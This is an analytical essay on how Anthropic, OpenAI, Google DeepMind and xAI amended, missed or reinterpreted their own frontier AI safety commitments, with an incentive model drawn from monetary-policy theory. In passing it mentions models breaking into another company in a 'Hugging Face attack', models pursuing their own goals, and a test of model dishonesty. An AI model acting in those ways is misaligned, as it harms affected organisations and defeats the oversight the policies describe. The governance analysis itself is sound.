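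There is no documented case of Google DeepMind missing one of its security levels, and its announcements do not mention lowering any. In the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, the company "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). Narrowing a threshold can delay a safeguard even if its security level stays the same, but the company also wrote that it continued to apply protections before models reached a threshold.

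Version 3.1 strengthened the framework in April 2026 by introducing Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessments and safeguards earlier. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction when it excluded some insiders, but the two companies may not mean the same people, since "insider threats" can mean anything from a careless contractor to an engineer with access to the weights.

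Frontier Risk describes the new level as a commitment, which would make it firmer than the recommendations of 2025. This matters if Google DeepMind ever falls short, because a developer has to explain missing its own requirement but can say it never promised to follow its own recommendation, particularly if other companies have not followed it either.

### xAI's missed date

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the simplest kind of deadline. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and set itself a date of 10 May for the final version. It missed that date, as the Midas Project noticed and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported.

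The final version mattered because the draft left important parts blank. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) lists a test of practical virology skills with a threshold of "X%", giving 15% as an example. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on this test in their own specialities. xAI wrote that it intended to choose the tests and set the thresholds in a future version.

xAI (2025) dated its Risk Management Framework 20 August, 102 days after the deadline. That is late compliance, if publishing a framework was all that xAI had promised. The company described the document as an outline of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which leaves it free not to use them.

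One threshold was also very easy to meet. xAI would release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models state things they do not believe when pressured. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. xAI planned to add thresholds based on other tests.

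xAI replaced this framework on 31 December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and issued another version in June 2026 that uses terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI. The earlier delay was easy to establish because xAI had named a date, and anyone could check whether it had published the framework by then.

### How far the cases are alike

Anthropic narrowed a security standard days before releasing the first model the standard covered. None of these three developers is known to have done the same. OpenAI came closest with GPT-5.3-Codex, when it interpreted a requirement in a way that excused it from adding safeguards.

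| Case | Original requirement | Documented shortfall | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Limits on risk with no exception for competitors | None | Changed the bar by adding a conditional exception |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Disputed | Kept the text and interpreted it narrowly |
| Models in the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | The same safeguards, and a halt for any Critical model | Gaps in monitoring, but no established breach of the framework | Stopped some work, then raised the bar |
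| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | A halt until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards | Some work fell short of the new security controls | Paused that work and restricted access at release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, by November 2026 | OpenAI's own safety standards | OpenAI needed more time to meet them | Held the model back |
| Google DeepMind, 2025–2026 | Recommended security levels | None | Raised the bar for misuse risks |
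| xAI, May 2025 | A final framework by 10 May | Missed by 102 days | Complied late, with weak thresholds |

What the OpenAI and Anthropic cases share is that the company interpreted its own requirements and decided whether it had met them.

OpenAI's conduct in August and September shows that a leading developer can stop valuable work when its safeguards are not ready. It is less clear how much its framework contributed to that decision. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), but acknowledged that the attack had made them more urgent. Anthropic was under no comparable pressure in May 2025, since its models had not recently broken into another company and few people outside Anthropic were paying attention to the wording of a footnote.

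## The case that a requirement changed at the deadline does not bind

A promise is useful when keeping it is difficult, because it changes nothing if one would have done the same thing anyway. Critics of Anthropic argue that its safety policy failed to bind the company in just those difficult cases.

A company might promise not to train a stronger model until it can protect the weights. That rule matters only if the protection is late and stopping would hurt the company. If its leaders can rewrite the rule at that moment, the company has in practice promised to wait unless it decides not to, which a company with no policy could also promise. Oliver Habryka argued that Anthropic's old policy never really specified when the company would pause, because it left out the deciding condition, which was whether the leadership thought pausing was a good idea. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance,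 made a similar point after Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, writing that people want commitments so that they can rely on them when circumstances are unfavourable.

Anthropic rejects the premise that it can change the policy at will. In May 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had a defined process, was rigorous about updates and needed board approval for them. Holden Karnofsky told critics in 2026 that the rewrite had taken a year of hard work, as he had started pushing for it in February 2025. A rule that takes a year to change does restrain a company that has to decide about a model next month. But the same procedure can be quick. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic brought two new versions into force within 44 days, and the second contained the insider amendment.

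Requiring board approval stops an executive from waiving a rule alone in the rush before a launch. It offers less protection when the whole leadership favours the change, because the directors are also responsible for the business. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to counterbalance this by appointing a majority of the board. Garrison Lovely noted in Obsolete that the Trust had been due to choose three of five directors by November 2024, but that six months later the company's website still listed only four directors.

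One Anthropic employee insisted that updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions". As examples of serious violations of the 2026 policy, he listed publishing a knowingly misleading Risk Report, retaliating against someone who reports noncompliance, and going ahead without approval from the board and the Trust on the grounds that competitors are worse. These prohibitions rule out secret and careless exceptions, so it is an exaggeration to claim that an amendable policy excludes nothing. But the critics' argument holds for decisions that the leaders agree on and are willing to defend in public, and a decision to keep developing a valuable model is likely to be one of them.

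### What Anthropic's staff had said

Anyone who read the policy could see that Anthropic was allowed to amend it. Many people expected a firmer commitment because of how Anthropic's employees talked about the policy.

Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, discussed the policy on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2024. He said he couldn't picture anyone getting a model exempted because a lot of money was at stake, and he described the escape clause as closer to a last resort than a loophole. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked what would happen if a model needed protection against state hackers and nobody knew how to provide it. He expected that Anthropic would have to choose between a long pause and a weaker policy. Joseph answered that the company should pause and put all its effort into safety and security. If that failed, he said, it should try to convince governments and other companies that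 the danger was imminent. Twenty-one months later, Anthropic faced a version of this choice and turned protection against states into a recommendation for the whole industry.

Joseph also told 80,000 Hours that the company had a process for changing the policy. His example of a legitimate change involved a test that turned out to be far too easy and didn't indicate danger. Replacing a bad test is different from dropping a safeguard because the company can't achieve it, and a listener could easily have concluded that Anthropic would only make the first kind of change.

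Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, was blunter when someone complained that the first policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this exchange as evidence that staff treated the policy as a firm commitment. Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the text set clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. His words do allow that reading. But if Anthropic may change the conditions, outsiders can learn little from them about what it will do when they are met, which is what the critic wanted to know.

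Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some also said they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. These were private conversations, so the claim rests on his memory, but Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supports the new policy, confirms the general picture. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas wrote that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments seem "much more ironclad" than they now are. He thought this showed poor judgement and included himself among those at fault.

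Official announcements gave a similar impression. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it was revising the policy "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. According to Thomas, staff were discussing something like the 2026 policy as early as January 2025.

Karnofsky's essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, opens by noting that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that the text had always contained an escape clause. He nevertheless accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The freedom to revise the policy is a good defense against the charge that Anthropic broke its rules, but not against the charge that it let people believe it had made a stronger promise than it had. GovAI also faults the company for failing to correct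 that belief.

### The people who relied on the promise

Mowshowitz argues that going back on a promise does harm even when it is the right decision. He doesn't want Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would, and says hardly any of the critics do. Habryka goes further and calls the old policy so unworkable that Anthropic was right to abandon it and should never have published it. Both still want to hold the company to account. Their complaint is about what others did because of the old policy, so showing that the new one is better does not answer it.

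Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Anthropic had benefited from the policy. In his view, the company and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary if-then rules at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. He suspected it had also helped attract investors, but couldn't confirm this. Mowshowitz adds that many people who feared AI had accepted the policy as a compromise in which they would tolerate Anthropic building powerful models for now, and the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind.

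Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but thought an older impression, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, had mattered more. He disputed the point about regulation. He wrote that Anthropic had hoped its example would make if-then rules easier to turn into law, and that if such rules work badly, it is better to find out in a voluntary trial than after a legislature has adopted them.

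Karnofsky was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what, and who made important decisions because of it. It is fair to ask for them, since the evidence is mainly recollections and a few old comments, and nobody has shown how many people would otherwise have chosen another job or cause. But Thomas's concession makes it hard to claim that the critics invented this reliance afterwards.

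The argument also applies much better to some changes than to others. The commitment to pause was the part of the policy that employees cited to outsiders, so people plausibly made plans around it. It is less likely that anyone took a job because of a footnote about which insiders the security standard covered. If the May 2025 amendment wronged people who had trusted the company, it did so mainly by showing them how Anthropic treated its requirements when the deadline arrived.

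For some critics, this was the second disappointment. Ruben Bloom recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 not to worry because the company had committed not to push the frontier. After it abandoned that idea, the case for trusting it depended on the scaling policy, which it has now changed as well. Anthropic's defenders reply that the company never officially promised to stay behind the frontier, and Habryka acknowledges that most of the evidence for such a promise is private. The scaling policy is a better example of a changed commitment because its text is public.

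### What employees can point to

Ryan Greenblatt was concerned that the insider amendment weakened employees' grounds for complaint. The same concern applies to any requirement an employee might want to invoke against a superior.

Joseph's interview with 80,000 Hours shows what such an employee stands to lose. If someone asked him to train a model and ignore the policy, he said, he would answer, "No, we said we would do that." He expected his own team to say the same to him. People can refuse this way without proving that the model is dangerous, because they only have to read the policy, which a junior engineer can do as well as the chief executive. Once the board amends the text, the engineer has to argue about the risk itself with people who know more and have more authority. Greenblatt added that colleagues would find such a complaint harder to understand.

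Employees can still object to an amendment before it passes. According to Thomas, many staff could read drafts close to the final 2026 policy for at least three months before it was published. It isn't publicly known whether they had a similar chance to comment on the insider footnote.

The employee who distinguished updates from violations had earlier said that a severe or wilful violation of the policy was one of the things that would turn him against the company. When critics asked whether the 2026 rewrite counted, he said it did not, because Anthropic had changed the policy instead of breaking it, and he thought the new version was better. He said he might still lose trust in the leadership over a bad enough update. He can therefore still object, but he now has to judge whether each update is bad, which is more disputable than whether the company did what the text required.

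Greenblatt doubted that ordinary employees had much influence over high-stakes decisions, although he thought evidence might change the leaders' minds. If he is right, employees lost less influence through the amendments than Joseph's account suggests. But the amendments still made refusal harder to justify, and publishing the new text does not change that.

### The example set for competitors

GovAI counts eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, many of them modeled on it. GovAI worries that some will treat the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the public risk assessments that Anthropic introduced in exchange. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't make. He also expects Anthropic's reasoning to encourage developers who never wanted to slow down, since it implies that restraint is pointless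 when rivals won't join in.

Karnofsky doesn't believe that a policy like this would make any leading developer pause for long, so he thinks little was lost by admitting it. Regulators may conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies, and he thinks they would be right.

The record so far does not support the precedent argument's prediction, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly tightened their rules in the months after Anthropic's rewrite. But this is weak evidence against it, because OpenAI had urgent reasons of its own to act after the Hugging Face attack, and a developer that quietly decides not to promise something would leave no trace. The worry about precedent is still reasonable, though no case has been documented.

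### How the critics differ

Some critics had always expected companies to change their safeguards rather than meet them. One person who commented on Greenblatt's post in May 2025 had long assumed that the policies were publicity, and that a company would revise either the policy or the tests if they ever got in the way of a release. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, wrote after the rewrite that AI companies break expensive safety promises as soon as they have to keep them. He could recall one exception, which did not involve a safety framework. He also asked for credit for having called Anthropic's policy empty. A commenter on thezvi's post was willing to give it, but asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

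This view explains the timing of the changes well. It explains less well why Anthropic built safeguards at considerable cost before releasing Claude Opus 4, or why a company that wanted only publicity would maintain a page tracking its own revisions. The commenter on Greenblatt's post conceded that the page counted slightly against his theory.

Greenblatt partly disagreed with him. He thought that Anthropic's employees, and probably its chief executive, sincerely believed in the policy, but he mostly agreed that it was toothless. If a requirement got in the way, he expected the leaders to do what they thought best. They might use the latitude in the text, edit it in a defensible way, or loosen it substantially and explain that other developers had worse precautions. Nine months later Anthropic did the last of these, almost exactly as he had described.

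He still saw several uses for such a policy. It might eventually include serious transparency commitments, which would not stop Anthropic but could make it widely known whether independent experts considered the risk large. A security standard set in advance could create expectations even if the company missed it. Anthropic might also use the policy to resist investors who wanted it to spend less on safety. The Risk Reports introduced in 2026 partly provide the transparency he hoped for.

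In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Lovely calls self-regulation a farce and argues that the public can't count on well-meaning companies to win the race. Critics like him want binding law and don't think a better-written policy would solve the problem. Joseph, who defended the policy, also told 80,000 Hours that such policies were no substitute for regulation.

Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to use its competitors' behaviour as an excuse to proceed almost regardless of the risk, and promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to hold back the general release of new advanced models may turn out to be such a pause. That would show that he misjudged the leadership's willingness to stop, but not by itself that the policy binds, because a company can also pause by choice.

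### The change and the way Anthropic announced it

Critics often complain both that Anthropic weakened a requirement and that it did so quietly. In Obsolete, Lovely accepted that a company should update its plans when it learns something new. He wanted the company to distinguish clearly between clarifying a detail and going back on a commitment, and to flag important changes.

Anthropic's best answer is that it published the changes. That is true of the insider amendment, which came with an explanation and a redline. "Quietly" more fairly describes how Anthropic withdrew the ASL-4 promise. Even Lovely, who was writing an article about that promise, had to add the withdrawal after the article was published.

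A redline also can't resolve the complaint about substance. It lets readers see that the company requires less of itself, but they can only object.

In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic gave up far more than it had in 2025, but it did so openly, with long explanations and no known breach to cover. Mowshowitz thanked the company for this and wrote that breaking a commitment officially is more honest than breaking it silently later or changing the policy just before a release. GovAI also preferred the open change to keeping a pause commitment that Anthropic would not have honoured.

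The remaining complaint about communication is that, in the years before the rewrite, employees described the policy as firmer than it was. Habryka and Mowshowitz want Anthropic to stop using the word "commitment" for its new pledges and to write instead that it intends to keep them. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy" as a compromise, but Mowshowitz rejected it because Anthropic can still change the policy.

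## The case for revising requirements that prove wrong or unachievable

The people who wrote the early requirements had to guess which attackers would matter and what engineers would be able to build in time. A requirement that nobody can change is only as good as those guesses. When Anthropic announced the 2026 rewrite of its policy, it recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first version in 2023. By 2026, they could browse the web, run code and take many steps on their own.

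If a company guessed wrong about which safeguards it would need, meeting its own requirements misdirects its effort. Suppose a policy demands near-perfect protection against one unlikely kind of theft. Engineers who spend six months on that protection can't spend those months defending against more likely attacks, so the company may end up less safe by complying in full than it would have been if it had revised the requirement.

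In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky argues at length for revising requirements that prove wrong or unachievable. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but he objects to the presumption that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and one commenter was astonished that others hadn't raised the financial conflict of interest. Readers have to take his word for what he saw inside the company, but they can judge most of his reasoning for themselves.

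### Rigid commitments and good targets

Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it anticipated the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they didn't. The less sure a company is that it can write a good commitment, the more cautious it should be about making one.

He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He says this is because a burdensome rule that achieves little can damage safety, not because he values business goals for their own sake. The employees who care most about safety often do the compliance work, which takes them away from work they consider more urgent. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and may eventually resent safety work in general.

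Karnofsky's example is ASL-3 security. Anthropic concentrated on protecting the model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but he worried that the company had neglected many small, dull improvements that would also have helped against other threats. He doesn't name a particular weakness that went unfixed as a result.

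From this experience he concludes that a good target is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. He suggests that a runner trying to beat a personal record will finish a 5K faster than one trying to beat the world record. The ASL-4 requirements did not meet this standard. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years, and people generally understood that the company would then have to protect its weights against states. Staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope the deadline did not come soon, and they no longer felt the urgency they had felt about ASL-3.

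Karnofsky uses "robustly beneficial" to mean that the company won't later wish it had spent the effort elsewhere. For instance, strong resistance to jailbreaks on a few subjects is valuable, but moderate resistance on many subjects might be worth more.

One weakness of this approach is that the company decides what is achievable. When Anthropic wrote its Roadmap, it asked the people who would do the work whether each goal seemed doable. That helps rule out unrealistic goals, but it also lets a team choose a target it would have reached anyway. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could build a system as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its public bug-hunting programme combined, yet it finished almost three months early. That may be because the team did very well or because the date was too cautious.

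Meeting an achievable target also doesn't show that a model is safe enough. The old requirements at least started from what would make it safe enough, as Anthropic's recommendations for the industry still do.

### The pressure on threshold judgements

An unachievable requirement can also distort the tests that trigger it. Karnofsky believed that if Anthropic declared a model to have crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the old policy would force it to pause or slow down, seriously harming the company with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track.

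Northgate, the imaginary developer, has a framework that requires protection against theft by states once a model substantially helps expert teams design a biological weapon, or once Northgate can't rule this out. Building that protection would take two years. In a trial, ten teams without the model complete an average of 10 out of 20 steps. Ten teams with the model complete an average of 14, which is 40% more.

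Two of the teams with the model had done similar work before, and both completed all 20 steps. If Northgate excludes them, the other eight average 12.5 steps, and the improvement falls to 25%. A reviewer then points out that the trial left out the hardest part of making a weapon. Northgate concludes that the model's help is not "substantial" and that the model is below the threshold.

Each of these decisions is defensible. But if crossing the threshold had only required adding another filter, the same staff would probably have written that they could not rule it out. They treated the missing part of the trial as a reason for confidence when it should have made them less certain. Northgate hasn't changed its framework, so outsiders have no amendment to criticise, and its board receives a more reassuring report than the evidence supports.

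In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether the pace of improvement has doubled, so a small difference in how that pace is measured could decide whether a model crosses the threshold.

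Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says the pressure existed and would have grown. One commenter replied that such pressure casts doubt on the company's ability to govern itself, and that Anthropic had responded by committing itself to even less. Karnofsky answered that he meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. This makes the motives look better, but an unintended bias can distort an assessment as much as an order can, and is harder to notice.

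Another remedy would be to keep the consequence but let someone else make the judgement. Karnofsky thought impartial reviewers would be hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company. By October 2026, however, Anthropic had agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

His explanation also suggests that threshold judgements should have become less contentious once the threat of a pause had mostly gone. Yet Anthropic reworded a threshold in three of its next four amendments. This is only slight evidence against him, because crossing a threshold still had some consequences and the rewordings may have been ordinary repairs. It does suggest, though, that lowering the stakes isn't enough to settle where the thresholds lie.

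### GovAI's three options

Anthropic could have left its commitment in place in February 2026 and dealt with the problem when a model crossed the next threshold. In their GovAI analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compare this option with dropping the commitment early.

If Anthropic had kept the commitment and paused, it would have fallen behind other developers and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could instead have invoked the escape clause and continued, but it would then have had an incentive to understate its own contribution to the danger.

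Karnofsky had a different objection to waiting for the escape clause. He thought hardly anyone would react when it was invoked, though some people expected it to alarm the public and lead to action. He also thought other developers would learn that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

GovAI's authors preferred the remaining option, which was to drop the commitment openly, explain why and add other measures. At first they viewed the change rather negatively, because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They grew more positive as they studied the new policy. No other leading developer explained its decisions to go ahead in the structured way the Risk Reports required, and the Roadmap's goals were more concrete than the old ASL-4 standards. The company also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's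 more effective safeguards, if it could do so at a comparable cost. They also thought less had been lost because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

They still worried that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending a release would not draw the same reaction as a pause, which would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They thought a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability level.

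These suggestions show that Anthropic had more than three options. It could have replaced a promise it didn't expect to keep with a smaller one that was just as firm. GovAI's comparison supports giving up the old promise openly, but it doesn't show that so much of the replacement had to be reports and non-binding goals. The argument from honesty also assumes that Anthropic would not have paused. If its leaders had been willing to pause, they could have kept the commitment honestly.

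### Whether "unachievable" means "unachievable without slowing down"

Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against states in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. He does not claim that it was impossible at any speed. But the old policy said Anthropic would accept slowing down, so having to slow down did not make the requirement unachievable.

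At least some people expected from the start that the requirement could not be met quickly. Oliver Habryka, who has an amateur background in computer security, says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they could not achieve this protection without drastic measures, and that nearly all of them dismissed him. He thinks their confidence also misled others, including some who wanted the United States to build powerful AI before China and assumed that China would be unable to steal it. In 2023, Karnofsky also doubted that such security was achievable if AI advanced very quickly. He supported the requirement anyway because he expected companies to object to anything unrealistic and to "figure something out" if necessary. Anthropic may still have learned a good deal about how the requirement worked in practice.

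Another commenter argued that Anthropic had always known it would face strong pressure to race, and that the point of a commitment is to prevent a bad situation by convincing everyone that you will keep your word even when it hurts, as a threat of nuclear retaliation is supposed to prevent a first strike. The comparison is limited because retaliation punishes the other side, while a pause by Anthropic could help its competitors. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. The commenter was also unsure that a credible promise would have prevented the race.

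Even a long pause might not be enough to show that some risks are low. Karnofsky points out that researchers don't know how large the risk from models pursuing their own goals is, and that some of the problems may not appear until systems are very advanced. A company could pause for years and still have only an educated guess about the size of this risk. If a policy requires the company to show that the risk is low before resuming, nobody can say when it would be allowed to start again.

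Karnofsky replied that even where time would help, a unilateral slowdown would do little good while the evidence was ambiguous and competitors continued. A company that paused while its biology tests were still inconclusive would have little evidence to persuade governments or competitors. He expected it to look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its competitors to find it easier to raise money and hire people. He also thought a company is more credible proposing a general slowdown when it is in the lead. He could imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but he could not describe them well enough to commit to one in advance.

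This argument is strong against anyone who wants a pause mainly as a warning to others, but weaker if the purpose is to give the company time to repair its own defences. The Straits Times reported that when Anthropic delayed its next model in late 2026, it moved more people to security and monitoring and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but a delay of weeks evidently allowed a lot of work. Finding so many issues also fits Karnofsky's worry that the company had neglected routine security.

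The delay came after Dario Amodei had publicly called for slower AI development, but the company did less on its own than he recommended. It adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones, while he proposed 60 to 90 days.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Karnofsky's case relies on developers being willing. Nathan Calvin of Encode had listed the 2026 rewrite among his reasons for questioning what kind of company Anthropic is, and Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions it had made for safety. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, these included aggressive filtering of biology questions and a delay to Mythos. The blogger agreed that the costs were substantial but thought circumstances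 had forced several of the decisions. The biology filters are a doubtful example of willingness because Anthropic built them to comply with its old policy.

### What carries over to the insider amendment

Karnofsky was defending the 2026 rewrite, and only some of his argument applies to the footnote Anthropic changed in May 2025.

Karnofsky's point about mistaken guesses applies best here. Anthropic said that the insiders it excluded from the requirement mattered little to the risks. If it was right, keeping the old wording could have imposed burdensome controls on researchers for little gain in safety. Karnofsky also thought the stricter version was unrealistic in the time available, which made it a poor target by his own criteria.

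The argument about competitors is much less convincing here. Protection against states might have required a pause of years, but Anthropic has not published an estimate of how long it would have needed to meet the older wording on insiders. Its policy allowed interim measures, and if these could have closed any gap within a few weeks, a short delay to Claude Opus 4 would hardly have threatened the company's place among the leading developers. If the older wording required constant supervision of researchers, the burden would have been much larger and would have continued after the release.

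The pressure on threshold judgements doesn't explain much either. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous, so the prospect of a demanding standard did not stop it from acting cautiously. The narrower footnote may have made that decision easier, which would count in favour of the amendment, but Anthropic did not give this as a reason.

Karnofsky's remarks on timing count against the 2025 amendment. He argued that postponing the 2026 rewrite until the last possible moment could send a much worse signal to other companies than a principled revision. In 2025 Anthropic changed the footnote eight days before the release. It had revised the policy six weeks earlier without changing that wording, though it may not have noticed the problem by then.

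The amendment also falls short of the open revision that GovAI preferred. Anthropic explained the new text but added no new obligation in exchange. It could have corrected the footnote and stated in the same changelog whether its security had met the earlier version. Karnofsky's case for revising bad requirements doesn't justify omitting that statement.

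## Whether an amendable requirement still produces safeguards

Holden Karnofsky and his critics both want a safety policy to make a company build protections it would otherwise put off. They disagree about how much of that pressure remains when the company can rewrite the policy. A small model with illustrative numbers helps show why.

### The incentive to prepare

A developer needs a safeguard in place by the time an AI model crosses a threshold. Under a fixed rule, a developer that isn't ready has to hold the model back, and it loses D. Under an amendable rule, it can change the requirement instead, and it loses A through criticism, reduced trust and management time. It will pick the option that loses it less, so its loss from a shortfall is the smaller of D and A.

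Suppose D is 100, A is 15, and a safety programme would raise the chance of being ready on time from 50% to 80%. This 30-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a shortfall is worth 0.30 × 100 = 30 to the developer under the fixed rule and 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 under the amendable rule. If the programme costs 10, its benefit to the developer exceeds its cost only under the fixed rule.

Now suppose the target is almost out of reach, and the same programme raises the chance of success only from 2% to 5%.

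| Chance of being ready, without and with the programme | Value under the fixed rule | Value under the amendable rule | Does a programme costing 10 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 30 | 4.5 | Only under the fixed rule |
| 2% and 5% | 3 | 0.45 | Under neither rule |

The top row supports critics of amendable policies. The option to amend removes 85% of the incentive even if the developer never uses it, because the developer decides on the programme before deciding whether to amend. The programme is worthwhile once a shortfall costs more than about 33, so a long notice period, an outside body with a veto, or anything else that raises the cost of amending, A, from 15 to 40 would make it worthwhile again.

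The bottom row supports the defenders' case. Under a fixed rule with a hopeless target, the developer expects to lose 98 without the programme and 95 with it. It has little reason to fund the programme and a strong reason to spend its effort arguing that the model is below the threshold. An easier target with a mild penalty could achieve more. If the developer loses 30 in embarrassment when it misses a published goal, and the programme raises the chance of meeting that goal from 40% to 80%, the programme cuts the expected loss by 12 and the developer funds it. This is roughly Karnofsky's argument for achievable targets.

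But whether a target is out of reach depends on which programmes the developer will consider. A crash programme that costs 60 and raises the chance from 2% to 90% would be worth 88 under the fixed rule and only 13.2 under the amendable one. The defenders therefore need to show that no such programme exists, or that it would cost more than the delay it prevents. Karnofsky makes the second kind of claim about protecting model weights from states. The only ways he saw to do it in time were a pause or something about as slow, so the programme would itself impose the kind of long delay it was meant to avoid.

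Neither D nor A includes the harm that other people would suffer if the developer released an unprotected model, so the figures show what a self-interested company would do, not what it ought to do. The calculation also leaves out the reasons most companies already have to build some safeguards. Stolen weights cost them money, and many of their employees care about safety. If those reasons alone are worth more than 10, the company funds the programme under either rule.

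A is also unlikely to stay at 15. It may fall after the first amendment, when people stop expecting the company to keep its rules, or rise because critics now read every changelog. A company can also abandon any voluntary policy, so the fixed-rule column is better understood as showing what happens when staff believe their leaders would accept the delay.

Finally, the model treats a company as one person deciding whether to spend 10. In a large company, much of the difficulty is getting dozens of teams to work on the same thing at the same time, and a public requirement can help with that whatever the penalty is.

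### Lohmann's costly override

Economists have studied a similar problem in monetary policy. A government can briefly raise output by promising low inflation and then allowing more once workers and firms have agreed on wages. Workers and firms expect this and settle on higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government let a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does set monetary policy. That keeps inflation down, but such a banker does too little to steady output after a severe shock.

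*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Susanne Lohmann, 1992) models a government that can override its central banker. The government first appoints the banker and fixes the penalty it will incur if it overrides her. Workers and firms then set wages, a shock hits output, and the banker chooses the inflation rate. The government can then accept her choice, or incur the penalty and choose the rate itself.

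Lohmann found that the best arrangement is to appoint a banker who is more averse to inflation than society, though not infinitely so, and to let the government override her at a positive but finite loss to itself. Without that loss, the government's original temptation would return, and if overriding were impossible, the country would be stuck with too weak a response to severe shocks. In normal times, the banker does as she sees fit. After an extreme shock, she gives the government just enough of what it wants to make overriding her not worth the loss, so it never overrides her.

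For safety policies, this suggests that how hard a rule is to amend matters more than whether the policy allows amendments. If amending the rule is harder than enduring a minor delay but easier than enduring a severe one, a developer will wait out the minor delay and rewrite the rule to escape the severe one. If amending is easier than enduring either delay, it will rewrite the rule in both cases. Critics and Karnofsky could both accept the harder process in principle. Critics would get a rule that holds against ordinary inconvenience, and Karnofsky would get a way out of one that would stop the company for years.

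However, the comparison fails in several ways. Lohmann's arrangement depends on two parties who want different things. At Anthropic, the same executives apply the policy and propose changes to it, and the board that approves the changes is also responsible for the business. Nobody has the banker's job, which is to care more about the danger than the company does and to act on that concern unless someone accepts a loss to overrule her. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest, but Anthropic only has to consult it on amendments.

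In her model, the government also fixes the burden of an override in advance and can't reduce it later, and everyone knows what it is. A developer, however, can affect how burdensome an amendment is by choosing when and how to announce it. Anthropic's insider amendment in May 2025 was probably a small burden, since it changed one footnote and few people noticed. The 2026 rewrite took a year of work and drew wide criticism. Staff deciding in 2024 how hard to prepare could not have known how burdensome either change would be.

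The most important difference is who benefits. The government in Lohmann's model shares society's goals, and its only weakness is that it is tempted to surprise people with inflation after they have set wages. When it gets the policy it wants after a severe shock, society is better off. A developer that amends a security requirement may save itself a costly delay while other people bear the added risk. Even if a penalty for amending ensures that the developer does so only when delay is expensive for the company, the change may not be good for everyone else.

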